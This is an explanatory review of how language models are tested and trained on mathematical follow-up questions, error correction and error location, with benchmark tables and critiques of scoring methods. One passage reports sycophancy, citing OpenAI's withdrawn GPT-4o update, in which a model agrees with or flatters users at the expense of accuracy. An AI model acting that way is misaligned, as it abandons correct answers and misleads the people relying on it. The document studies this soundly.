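# Training and testing language models on follow-up questions about their own solutions

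## What a model is asked to do after its first answer

For a long time, researchers measured language models' mathematical skill by asking one question and marking the answer at the end of the solution. This leaves out much of ordinary use, in which people ask further questions about the solution or object to it. Researchers now test and train for this second stage separately, but it is hard to tell what a better score means. A model may do better on later questions because it makes better use of its earlier work, but it may also have started from better first answers or simply had more tries.

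*MathChat* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, made of mathematical conversations. In one problem, John buys two pairs of shoes for each of his three children, at $60 a pair, and the model is asked how much he pays. Three children with two pairs each makes six pairs, and six times $60 is $360.

### Three ways to continue

A model's *first pass* is its answer to this question with no earlier attempt in its context. The question and answer together make one *turn*, which some papers call a "round".

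Suppose someone now asks what John would pay if the shop charged half price for each child's second pair. The model has to keep the children, the pairs and the price from the first turn and change one condition. Three pairs at $60 and three at $30 come to $270. The person might then ask how much each payment would be if John paid that bill in three equal parts. The answer is $90, but the question doesn't state the total, so the model has to get it from the earlier turns. Both are *follow-up questions*, new questions that refer back to the problem or answer of an earlier turn.

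In *error correction*, the model is shown a wrong solution and must produce the right answer. Liang and colleagues supply a solution that treats $60 as the price of both of a child's pairs, rather than of each pair, and multiplies it by three to get $180. The user replies that this is "not quite right" and asks the model to look at the calculation again. The hint is a little misleading, because the multiplication is correct and the mistake is in the earlier reading of the price. Another of their wrong solutions adds two pairs to three children, gets five pairs, and gives John's total as $300. Both solutions contain *planted errors*, meaning errors that the testers put there.

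The model might also arrive at $180 on its own and then receive feedback on that attempt, which makes the mistake the model's *own error*. The input text could be identical to that in the planted case. But testers can plant the same error for every model, while a model's own errors tend to occur where that model is weak, and a model that misread the price once may well misread it again.

All of these continuations call for *reflection*, which here means reasoning that takes an earlier answer as part of its input, to extend, check or revise it. *Learn Beyond The Answer* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly, following a 1982 book on mathematical thinking by Stacey, Burton and Mason that defines reflecting as to "review thoughtfully, consider alternatives and follow extensions". A student can do much of this before handing anything in, and so can a model that checks its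 work halfway through a long solution. Here, such checking counts as part of the first answer, because the model's input contained no earlier answer when it began.

### Kinds of feedback

*Binary feedback* is a verdict of right or wrong, with no explanation. *MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of problem solving over several turns, uses the message "Your answer is wrong." *Language feedback* describes what is wrong or what to try, for example that $60 buys one pair of shoes, not two.

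*Oracle feedback* comes from comparing the answer with the known correct one, and it can be a verdict or a text. If the model answers $180 and the correct answer is $360, a reviewer who has the correct answer can say with certainty that $180 is wrong. They can also say that the total is too small by a factor of two, which reveals the answer. A reviewer without the correct answer has only the solution to go on, and may object to a correct step. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues separately vary whether the feedback is a verdict or a text and whether the language model writing it has the correct solution.

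Most people who ask a model for help have no answer sheet, so a test with oracle feedback may be easier than most real use. Wang and colleagues argue that telling a model only whether its answer is correct is realistic for problems that are "hard to solve directly, but easy to verify". That seems right for a program that crashes when run, but less clearly so for a shoe bill, where checking the total takes about as much work as computing it.

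### The difference in symbols

Zhang and colleagues write these situations as conditional probabilities. In slightly simplified form, a first pass is

P(a | q)

which is the probability that the model writes the answer a when its input is the question q. The vertical bar means "given". The third turn of a series of follow-up questions is

P(a₃ | q₁, a₁, q₂, a₂, q₃)

Here q₁ is the shoe problem, q₂ is the question about half price, and q₃ is the question about three equal payments. The model's answers to the first two are a₁ and a₂, and a₃ is the answer being tested. Because a₁ and a₂ come from the model itself, a mistake in either can make a₃ wrong. A model that wrongly put the half-price bill at $240 would answer $80 and lose the mark for the third turn, even though it divided correctly.

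Error correction is

P(a | q, a_wrong, f)

where a_wrong is the planted solution and f is binary feedback to the effect that a_wrong is wrong. The f matters more than its size suggests. Without it, the model must first find out whether there is any mistake to correct, which Liang and colleagues treat as a separate task. Feedback on the model's own attempt has the same form as error correction, with the model's answer a₁ in the place of a_wrong and whatever feedback the tester chooses in the place of f.

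The model is the same in each of these expressions, and only the text to the right of the bar changes. The earlier turns and the new question form one longer text, which the model continues. Skill at one task need not bring skill at the other, because a model may have been trained on many inputs that contain only a question and very few that contain a flawed solution.

*Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), adds a distinction that matters when comparing models. In some tests, such as error correction with planted mistakes, the whole history is fixed in advance, so every model starts from the same text. In others, the next message depends on what the model has just written, so two models may soon be working from quite different conversations. Follow-up questions fall somewhere between, at least in Liang and colleagues' version, where the testers write the questions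 beforehand but the model writes the answers in the history.

### Four outcomes of a second turn

When a model answers the same problem twice, each answer is right or wrong, which leaves four possibilities.

| First answer | Second answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $360 | $360 | Right stays right |
| $360 | $180 | Right becomes wrong (a *loss*) |
| $180 | $360 | Wrong becomes right (a *repair*) |
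| $180 | $300 | Wrong stays wrong |

Accuracy on the second turn mixes all of these with the quality of the first pass. Let p₁ be the share of problems the model gets right at first, l the share of those right answers that it then loses, and r the share of its wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy after the second turn is then

p₂ = p₁(1 − l) + (1 − p₁)r

Finding out whether reflection improved requires looking at l, the share of right answers the model loses, and r, the share of wrong answers it repairs, because second-turn accuracy and the change between turns also depend on first-turn accuracy. A hypothetical model that starts with 60% right, loses a tenth of its right answers and repairs a quarter of its wrong ones finishes at 54% + 10% = 64%. If training raises its first-turn accuracy to 80% and leaves l and r unchanged, it finishes at 72% + 5% = 77%. Second-turn accuracy has risen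 by 13 points, and the change between turns has gone from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 3, although the model loses and repairs answers at the same rates as before.

Even a repair does not show that the model used its earlier answer. If a model solves the shoe problem on half of its independent tries, starting over without the first attempt will fix half of its wrong answers. Testers measure this with *repeated sampling*, in which they draw several first-pass answers to the same problem, with no feedback between them, and count how often a correct one appears.

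A tester who follows up only on wrong answers will miss losses, the cases where a model changes a right answer to a wrong one. Error-correction tasks miss them too, because they always start from a wrong solution.

### GSM8K and MATH

Counting outcomes this way requires problems with one answer that a program can check, and two collections supply many of them. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, with written solutions. Each problem takes two to eight steps, mostly basic arithmetic. The shoe problem comes from GSM8K. The version that Zhang and colleagues use has 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing.

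*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. Each has a worked solution with the final answer in a box. A program compares the model's boxed answer with the correct one and accepts equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2.

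In their original form, both collections test only a model's first solution to each question, and the mark depends only on the final answer. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning, so "right" in the table above means only that the final number was correct.

### Two ways to train

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model that can already write to reproduce written example answers. For each example, the training program computes the probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise those probabilities. It does this by reducing the cross-entropy loss, −Σ log P(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁), where q is the question and aᵢ is the i-th token of the answer. Cobbe and colleagues compute the loss over all the tokens of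 a training example, while Zhang and colleagues compute it only over the tokens of the output. The choice matters because if an example contains the $180 solution followed by its correction, a loss over every token also trains the model to write the $180 solution. Ordinarily, an example consists of a question and a correct solution, so training raises P(a | q), the probability of the solution given the question. Training reflection more directly requires other kinds of examples. These may be conversations with an earlier answer in the input, or solutions followed by a *reflective section* that gives another method and a related problem, as in the reflective augmentation of Zhang and colleagues.

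*Reinforcement learning* does not require a written solution for the model to copy. The model makes its own attempts, a program or a judge scores them (for the shoe problem, perhaps 1 for $360 and 0 for anything else), and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a conversation of T turns, Li and colleagues give the general aim as maximizing J = E[u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T], where uₜ is the score at turn t and E is the average over the conversations that the model produces. With a single turn, only the first answer counts. With more turns, later answers count too, and the mistakes in the history can be the model's own. However, a model can get the maximum total by answering $360 at once and repeating it, without getting any better at correcting a wrong answer of $180.

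### Why the later turns matter in practice

Many conversations with a model continue after its first answer. Wang and colleagues report that about 73% of 94,000 conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of exchanges between people and ChatGPT, had more than one turn. Users chose which conversations to share and may have preferred longer ones. More recently, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its model Claude from one week in January and found that in 85.7% of them people built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first and moving on. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so the figure does not apply to all use of Claude.

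In tutoring and programming, most of the work comes after the first answer. A tutor's hint changes what the student writes next, and, as Li and colleagues note, a suggested fix to a program may produce a new error message that the model then has to address. Programming is also a common use of language models. In a March report on how people use its models, Anthropic (2026) classed 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer service, as computer and mathematical tasks.

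A model should revise its answer when it is wrong and keep it when it is right, but the person overseeing it often does not know which is the case. "Are you sure?" is the same message after $180 as after $360, so a model that always gives way, or never does, will get one of the two cases wrong. Giving way too readily is a familiar fault in commercial systems. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes how the company withdrew an update to one of its models and began changing its training to reduce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy covers much more than abandoning correct answers, but questioning a sycophantic model to check its work will sometimes make the work worse.

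## Building and scoring a test of follow-up questions

Liang and colleagues built MathChat's follow-up task from all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, each problem with its correct answer and asked it to write two follow-up questions. The first had to be "more challenging than the original problem, but logically connected to it", and the second had to be harder still. Each question had to have a single value as its answer.

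GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers used for marking. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude then checked and revised these answers several times, until 92.4% of the problems had passed. The researchers wrote the follow-up questions and solutions for the remaining 100 or so problems by hand. They then checked 50 problems drawn at random and found all of them correct.

Finding no errors in a sample of 50 items is limited evidence that the full set is accurate. If 6% of the items were faulty, a random sample of 50 would still contain no faulty items nearly one time in twenty. To rule out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence, the researchers would have needed to check about 300 items and find no errors.

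During the test, the model answers the GSM8K question, then the second and third questions. Its earlier answers stay in the conversation whether they are right or wrong. After each reply, a program compares the last number with the reference answer. This takes little effort and usually works, but the program would pick out the 6 instead of the 360 in "John pays $360 for the 6 pairs". In one of the paper's sample conversations, three good causes share a sum of money equally. A model correctly calculates that each gets $149.60, but it ends with "The answer is 149" and is marked wrong. The mark is fair because the final answer is wrong, but the mistake has nothing to do with following a conversation.

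### Accuracy by turn

The table gives Liang and colleagues' results for eight of the eleven models they tested. LLaMA2-chat, Mistral-Instruct and Gemma-it are small general-purpose models that anyone can download. WizardMath and DeepSeek-Math are about the same size but trained specifically for mathematics. The three GPT models are general-purpose models from OpenAI. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the scores are now mainly useful for working out what a test like this can show. The last column gives the researchers' prediction for the second turn, calculated here before rounding.

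| Model | First turn (x₁) | Second turn (x₂) | Third turn | x₁² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-chat | 15.1% | 11.7% | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 32.1% | 20.4% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Gemma-it | 37.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% | 14.1% |
| WizardMath | 83.2% | 44.8% | 36.9% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 79.4% | 48.2% | 35.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.7% | 55.3% | 45.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.6% | 76.4% | 73.4% | 89.5% |
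| GPT-4o | 95.7% | 77.7% | 73.0% | 91.5% |

WizardMath and DeepSeek-Math beat GPT-3.5-turbo on the original questions but fall well behind it on the follow-ups. The researchers conclude that training on single questions has left the specialised models poor at continuing a conversation.

Some of the gap could come from the input format, since these models had mostly trained on isolated questions. The researchers therefore tested them both in a chat format and with the whole history put into one question, and reported the better result. They write in one place that combining the history this way clearly helped on follow-up questions, but in another that it made no significant difference, so it is hard to say how much the format matters.

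### Does equal skill predict the square?

Liang and colleagues also compare each model's second-turn accuracy with a predicted value. They reason that a model that is equally good on every turn should get the second answer right only when it solves both questions, so its second-turn accuracy should be x₁², the square of its first-turn accuracy. The predicted accuracy for WizardMath is 69.2%, but it scored 44.8%. They report that all the specialised models fall below the prediction and all the general-purpose models beat it, and they take this as evidence that the specialised models reason poorly within dialogues.

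The paper's table supports only part of this. All five specialised models fall short of the prediction, but among the general-purpose models only the three small ones beat it. GPT-3.5-turbo misses it by half a point, which is well within chance for 1,319 problems, while GPT-4-turbo misses it by 13 points and GPT-4o by 14. The models split by how well they did on the first pass, rather than by whether they are general-purpose or specialised.

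The prediction itself is also doubtful. Let a be the model's accuracy on the second question when its first answer was right, and b its accuracy when its first answer was wrong. Then

x₂ = x₁a + (1 − x₁)b

This equals x₁² if a = x₁ and b = 0, that is, if the follow-up is as hard for the model as the original question and a wrong first answer always leads to a wrong follow-up answer.

A model can often get the second answer right after getting the first wrong. In one of the paper's sample conversations, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the first question asks for the total. The second asks what he spends in July if he spends 20% more than in June. A model needs the June figure of $440 but not the total, so it could add up the two months wrongly and still get July right. If a follow-up didn't depend on the first answer and was equally hard, a and b would both equal x₁, and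 so would x₂. The right prediction for GPT-4o would then be 95.7%, which makes its 77.7% look worse.

The more likely explanation for GPT-4o's shortfall is that a is much lower than x₁. GPT-4o got only 4.3% of the first questions wrong. Even if all those mistakes spoiled the next answer, they would explain only 4.3 of the 22.3 percentage points it lost on the second turn. So GPT-4o answered the first question correctly and the follow-up wrongly on at least 18% of all the problems. For WizardMath the corresponding minimum is 38%. This should be expected, because the researchers had asked GPT-4 for harder questions.

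There is a third difficulty, which concerns the weak models. Suppose a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Its first-turn accuracy is 50%. If each follow-up is as easy or as hopeless as the problem it belongs to, its second-turn accuracy is also 50%, not 25%. More generally, if a model has probability pᵢ of solving problem i and the same probability of solving its follow-up, and it needs both, then

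x₂ = average of pᵢ² = x₁² + variance of pᵢ

so equal skill predicts a range from x₁² up to x₁. For LLaMA2-chat the range is 2.3% to 15.1%, and its actual 11.7% falls comfortably inside. It "beats" the square without any special talent for dialogue. For GPT-4o the range is 91.5% to 95.7%, and 77.7% is far below it. A score above the square therefore tells us very little. A score below it does tell us that the second turn was harder for the model, but not why.

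GPT-4o's score drops 18 points between the first and second turns but less than 5 between the second and third, although the questions were supposed to get harder again. GPT-4-turbo follows the same pattern. If accumulating mistakes were the main cause, the decline would probably be steadier. A single large drop looks more like the effect of moving from GSM8K's questions, which people wrote, to questions that GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4's questions may be harder, less clear, or in some cases wrongly marked. They were also new, while the GSM8K questions had been public since 2021 and may have been in some models' training data.

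### Separating the causes of a drop

A tester can investigate these causes by running each follow-up in more than one way. The shoe problem and its half-price follow-up serve as an example.

| What the model sees | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The original shoe problem | $360 | A |
| The half-price problem, rewritten to stand alone | $270 | B |
| The shoe problem, a correct solution, then the half-price question | $270 | C |
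| The shoe problem, the model's own solution, then the half-price question | $270 | D |

Liang and colleagues measured A and D. With B and C as well, the drop splits into parts:

A − D = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − D)

A − B comes from the difficulty of the new question, B − C from having to answer it within a conversation, and C − D mostly from the model's own earlier mistakes. If a model scores 90%, 78%, 80% and 74%, its accuracy falls by 16 points between the original problem and the follow-up. Harder questions lower it by 12 points and the model's own errors by 6, while the conversation raises it by 2 because the model does slightly better with a correct solution in view than without one.

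That last figure is useful for measuring reflection. If C is higher than B, the earlier solution has helped, but perhaps only as a worked example of the right method. To check, the tester can show a correct solution to a different problem of the same type and see whether it helps as much.

Whether to carry forward the model's answer or the correct one depends on what the test is for. Someone choosing a tutoring system probably wants to carry forward the model's own answer, because students will see the system's mistakes. The correct answer should be preferred for comparing how well two models build on earlier work, since both then start from the same text. But a model may be worse at continuing another writer's solution than its own. Sampling several first answers from the model and carrying forward a correct one avoids this problem, provided the model solves the problem at least occasionally.

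In *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) instead asked a follow-up only when the model had answered the first question correctly. Their benchmark covers 44 skills from the kindergarten to eighth-grade mathematics curriculum that most American states use. Some follow-ups change a number in the original problem, and others add new information. Because no wrong final answer can carry over from the first question, failures on the follow-up are easier to interpret. But each model gets a different set of follow-ups, and stronger models get more follow-ups to hard problems. Comparisons between models should therefore use only the problems whose first question they all answered correctly.

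In one of their cases, Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, failed to use answers it had already got right. It correctly multiplied two fractions on 57% of the problems of that type. When the next question asked it to multiply the result by a third fraction, it tended to start again with all three numerators and all three denominators. This made the arithmetic harder, and it got everything right on only 8% of the problems.

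Mishra and colleagues count a problem as solved only if the model answers the first question and all its follow-ups correctly, which makes drops in accuracy look larger. On adding and subtracting fractions, GPT-4o fell from 90% to 61%, but these problems can have two follow-ups, asked in separate conversations. If every problem had both, and success on one did not affect success on the other, a success rate of 82% on each follow-up would produce this drop, because 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.82 is about 0.61. Liang and colleagues report accuracy on each turn, which is easier to interpret.

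Teachers often give credit for correct work on a wrong starting figure, but neither team does. To credit $80 payments correctly worked out from a mistaken $240 bill, a tester would need a program that recalculates the expected answer from the model's earlier answers. Such scoring would show whether a model can't continue from its own work or is continuing correctly from a mistake.

### Checking the questions by hand

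Another sample conversation from Liang and colleagues shows why someone should solve the questions. A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, so 3 bolts in total. The follow-up asks how many bolts one robe needs if it takes "twice as much white fiber as initially stated". The original amount of white was 1 bolt, so the new amount is 2 and the total is 4, but the reply in the figure ends with 6.

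The model may have reached 6 by doubling the whole robe, or by reading the question as asking for twice as much white as blue. The figure shows a model's replies, not the reference answers, so the 6 does not show that the benchmark marks this question wrongly. But if a reference answer did contain this mistake, every model that answered 4 would be marked wrong. Having two language models check each other would not reliably prevent this, because both may well misread the question in the same way.

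A checker should also look for follow-up questions that a model could answer without reading anything that came before. The robe's third question is an example. It asks for the total number of bolts in three robes when the first takes 3 bolts and each later robe takes one more than the robe before. The answer is 3 + 4 + 5 = 12, and every number needed to reach it is in the question. Of the four follow-ups in the robe and Joseph conversations, only the one about dividing what is left of Joseph's July money needs the answer to an earlier question. The researchers chose these two conversations as illustrations, so the proportion may be different in the full set. Still, a test of building on earlier answers should consist mainly of questions that require them, and a checker can label each question by whether it does.

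For some kinds of problem, a tester can avoid relying on reference answers written by a language model. Mishra and colleagues first generate each problem as a set of equations and solve it with an algebra program. GPT-4 then turns the equations into a story. To catch stories that don't match the equations, GPT-4 translates each story back into equations without seeing the originals, and the researchers discard the problem if the new equations give a different answer. They checked 245 problems by hand before applying this filter and found 30 bad ones. The filter caught 25 of the 30 and wrongly discarded 7 good problems. The method works only for problems that can be written as equations.

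### A newer follow-up test: KMP-Bench

*From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents KMP-Bench, a set of tests for mathematics tutoring up to eighth grade. One test is designed like MathChat's follow-up task. The model answers an original problem and then two increasingly hard follow-ups, with its own answers carried forward. The problems come from nine collections instead of one and cover more of the curriculum.

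The researchers were also stricter about the questions. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write them, with instructions to build each one on the earlier problems, explain the connection, solve the new question, and revise it if something was wrong. Several models then attempted each follow-up, given correct solutions to the earlier problems, and the researchers kept only the questions that a majority answered correctly. This removes many faulty questions, but it also removes sound ones that were too hard for most of the models, so the test is easier than the original set.

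Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest on the final turn, with 91.2%, against 84.1% for GPT-4o. It may be the best of these models at the task, but it also wrote the questions, which may have helped it. Mishra and colleagues faced the same problem, since GPT-4 had worded their questions and the closely related GPT-4o came first. They had Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus write a second set, a tenth of the size, and GPT-4o still did better than Claude 3 Opus. The same check would be worth doing here.

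Specialised mathematical training need not put a model behind on follow-ups, although it has been claimed to make models worse at conversation. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models come in general and mathematical versions. On the final turn of KMP-Bench, the mathematical version scores 76.1% against 71.0% for the general one at the smaller size, and 83.2% against 82.2% at the larger. The training may still have lowered accuracy on later turns relative to the first, but readers can't tell because Shi and colleagues calculated accuracy for each turn and published only the last. Without the first turn, readers also can't separate skill at follow-ups from skill at mathematics.

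### The cost of spreading one task over several turns

All these follow-ups ask something new, so the drop always partly reflects the change in questions. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by keeping the task the same and changing only how the information arrives. In one of its GSM8K problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the conversation version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then reveals the rate, the target and the melting in later turns, at most one fact per turn. Another language model plays the user and decides which fact to reveal next.

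As a control, the researchers put the same separate facts into one message as a list. On the GSM8K problems, GPT-4o scored 93.8% with the original wording, 91.9% with the list and 67.9% when the facts came out over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, scored 90.2%, 89.3% and 64.3%. The list scores were close to the originals, so rewording the problems did little harm. Across fifteen models and six kinds of task, including programming and database queries, scores fell by an average of 39% from the original wording to the conversation. Models could make several attempts during the conversation, which ended at the first correct answer, but they still did worse than with a single attempt at the full problem.

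The models also became much less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times and measured the gap between a model's better and worse runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles of its scores). The gap more than doubled in conversation, while the scores of the better runs fell by only 16%, so the models could often do the task but not reliably. A tester who runs each conversation only once will see the lower average but miss the inconsistency.

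According to the researchers, part of the trouble is that models answer too early, fill in missing facts with guesses, and then rely on their own wrong attempts when the real facts arrive. This last fault is a failure of reflection. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead blame a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants. The two accounts seem compatible, since a model that takes Jay's opening question as a demand for an immediate answer will have to guess.

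One cannot subtract 25 points from a MathChat drop and attribute the rest to difficulty, because a follow-up question in MathChat is supposed to be answerable when the user asks it. The model doesn't have to guess at missing facts. Laban and colleagues argue that such tests therefore overestimate how well models cope with real conversations.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, show that training can remove most of the drop in accuracy. They first fine-tuned models on conversations in which the assistant waits, or asks for what is missing, until it has all the facts. Then they used each model as its own teacher: one copy read the complete list of facts, while the other read the conversation, including its own earlier replies. Training moved the second copy's probabilities for each token of the final answer towards those of the first. The table gives accuracy on about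 100 GSM8K problems, each run ten times.

| Model | Facts in one list: before | after | Facts over several turns: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2% | 52.6% | 39.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 72.3% | 44.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0% | 82.6% | 58.9% | 78.7% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2% | 77.8% | 54.4% | 77.1% |
| Phi-4 | 89.4% | 88.0% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, learning to wait raised accuracy in conversation from 44.7% to 55.6%, and the self-teaching stage raised it to 71.7%. Better first-pass skill cannot explain these gains, because accuracy on the list stayed about the same or fell, which a table with only the conversation scores would not have shown.

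It is less clear that the models became better at revising their answers. After training, they mostly waited for the facts before answering, so they had fewer wrong attempts to recover from. Chen and colleagues ran a small trial in which the user stated false values and later corrected them. The only model they tested kept roughly the same accuracy, but the mistake it had to recover from was the user's. To find out whether such a model can recover from a wrong solution, a tester has to put one in the conversation.

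## Testing error correction with planted mistakes

Two MathChat tasks begin with a wrong solution. In error correction, that solution appears as the model's own earlier answer, and the user says it is wrong but not why. In error analysis, the user offers to solve a problem and asks the model to analyse the solution and "correct it if I make errors". The user's solution is always wrong, but the model isn't told this, so it has to find the error before it can explain or correct it.

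Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write a separate batch of wrong solutions for each task and told it to include a common misunderstanding. They could confirm that a solution was wrong by comparing its final answer with GSM8K's. GPT-4 also sorted 500 of the error-correction mistakes by type. Calculation errors made up 41.8%, reasoning errors 32.6% and conceptual errors 9.6%. In another 13.8%, the solution was ambiguous or unclear, so a model may have no definite step to correct.

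A program scores error correction by checking the last number in the reply, as it does for follow-up questions. Error analysis requires an explanation, so GPT-4 gives each reply three scores from 1 to 5, for following the instructions, diagnosing the error and correcting the solution. A wrong or irrelevant diagnosis scores 1, a moderately accurate one 3, and a detailed and accurate one 5.

| Model | First pass | Error correction | Error diagnosis (1–5) | Corrected solution (1–5) |
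|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-chat | 15.1% | 38.8% | 1.83 | 1.87 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 32.1% | 51.2% | 2.82 | 2.77 |
| Gemma-it | 37.6% | 46.2% | 2.05 | 3.11 |
| WizardMath | 83.2% | 68.2% | 1.81 | 1.95 |
| DeepSeek-Math | 79.4% | 74.3% | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.7% | 75.9% | 3.64 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.6% | 81.1% | 4.35 | 4.45 |
| GPT-4o | 95.7% | 83.1% | 4.60 | 4.68 |

### Correcting or starting again

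DeepSeek-Math reached the right answer on 74.3% of the error-correction problems, but its diagnoses averaged only 1.38 out of 5. GPT-4o did well on both, with 83.1% and 4.60. A model can do well at error correction with very little skill at diagnosis because, once the user says that $180 is wrong, it can ignore that solution and work out the shoe bill from the beginning. The program counts $360 as a successful correction either way.

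Liang and colleagues noticed that models trained only to solve problems tend to give completely new solutions. The models they trained on mathematical conversations tried to improve the earlier attempt instead, and scored slightly lower. The researchers suspect that faulty training examples are the cause. Either way, the task gives no credit for using the earlier work.

A model that always took the shortcut would score about the same on error correction as on its first pass, but most models in the table don't. Liang and colleagues say that general-purpose models are better at correcting errors than at solving problems, and that the reverse is true of specialised models. But GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, which are general-purpose, also score about 13 points lower on error correction. The only large gains are among the three small general-purpose models, and the largest is LLaMA2-chat's, from 15.1%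 to 38.8%.

These small models probably benefit from GPT-4's writing, because a wrong solution by GPT-4 may contain several correct steps that a weaker model can copy. Using an earlier solution this way is reflection, but the gain depends on which model wrote the solution. LLaMA2-chat's own wrong answers would probably help it less.

GPT-4o's loss is harder to explain. On at least 12.6% of the problems, it found the right answer on its own but not after seeing a wrong solution, so it would have done better to start again. It may have followed the reasoning in the wrong solution. Some correct replies may also have been marked wrong, since a reply that ended with "$360, not $180" would count as 180.

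A tester can measure how much a model relies on the shortcut by presenting each problem in three ways: alone, with a statement that the answer is not $180, and with both that statement and the full wrong solution. If the model performs the same in the second and third cases, it has not benefited from seeing the solution's steps.

### Noticing an error without a warning

Error analysis partly prevents a model from taking the shortcut of just solving the problem, because it must also explain the error. The specialised models often misread the request. Some repeated the wrong solution and others confirmed that it was correct. DeepSeek-Math clearly had the mathematical ability, since it can solve 79% of the same problems unaided, but it averaged 1.47 for its corrected solutions. It also averaged only 1.87 for following the instructions, so its 1.38 for diagnosis may reflect a poor grasp of the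 request more than an inability to find errors.

The two tasks differ in other ways besides the warning, so their results are hard to compare. In error correction the wrong solution appears as the model's own, while in error analysis it comes from the user. A program marks one task and GPT-4 marks the other. GPT-4 is also closely related to the two models with the highest marks, and it may favour answers that resemble its own.

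Every solution in the error-analysis task is wrong, so a model that objected to everything would never raise a false alarm. The task therefore can't distinguish a model that checks carefully from one that habitually objects. Including correct solutions would make it possible to tell them apart, and would also expose losses.

### Finding the first wrong step

Naming the first wrong step in a solution is a stricter test, and a program can mark it. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models this task, using wrong solutions to 1,002 GSM8K problems and 2,077 MATH problems. People had already labelled the first error in each solution. The models saw the wrong solution alone, and then with a correct reference solution as well.

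In another condition, the model first used the reference to rewrite the wrong solution, changing only what was wrong, and then used this corrected copy for comparison. The table shows four of the models, with their accuracy when solving the problems themselves in the third column.

| Model | Problems | Solves the problem | Finds the step: no reference | With reference | With corrected copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
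| Llama3.1-405B | GSM8K | 92.2% | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 77.5% | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | GSM8K | 83.9% | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | GSM8K | 83.1% | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Llama3.1-405B | MATH | 69.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | MATH | 76.2% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | MATH | 85.4% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | MATH | 87.3% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

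Picking a step at random would find the mistake 18.3% of the time on the GSM8K problems and 9.5% on the MATH problems, whose solutions are longer. All the models beat this without a reference solution. Even when given a correct solution, none found the mistaken step in more than about 64% of the GSM8K cases or half of the MATH cases.

A reference solution may be of limited help in finding an error because it may use a different method. In one example, the wrong solution takes six steps and introduces an unknown x, while the reference takes three steps and has no x. A corrected copy of the wrong solution follows the same method, so the first difference between the two should mark the error. The corrected copy helped most of the models.

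Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a specialised model, got worse. Its corrected copies often kept the first wrong step and then made further false deductions so that the answer would match the reference. In a hand-checked sample, 69.6% of its copies were correct, compared with more than 93% for every other model. Yet in the case the researchers show, it could solve the same problem, including the disputed step, when it worked alone.

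Across all six models, solving a problem was only weakly related to finding the error in someone else's solution. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) gives examples from a tutoring system based on GPT-4. The tutor solved one MATH problem correctly but, when checking a solution to it, placed the first error one step too late. It failed to solve another problem but correctly judged that a solution to it contained no errors, although a tutor that approved every solution would also have been right in that case.

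Srivatsa and colleagues also found that when an error came from misunderstanding the question, models tended to locate it much too late in the solution. In the shoe problem, this would mean identifying the error as the multiplication that gave $180, as the user's hint in MathChat does, rather than the earlier misreading of the price.

People also disagree about which step contains the first error. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked six annotators to check solutions to hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Physics derivations are much harder to judge than shoe bills, but a model that names a neighbouring step may still have noticed the error. It would be fairer to report separately how often a model detects an error and how often it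 locates it.

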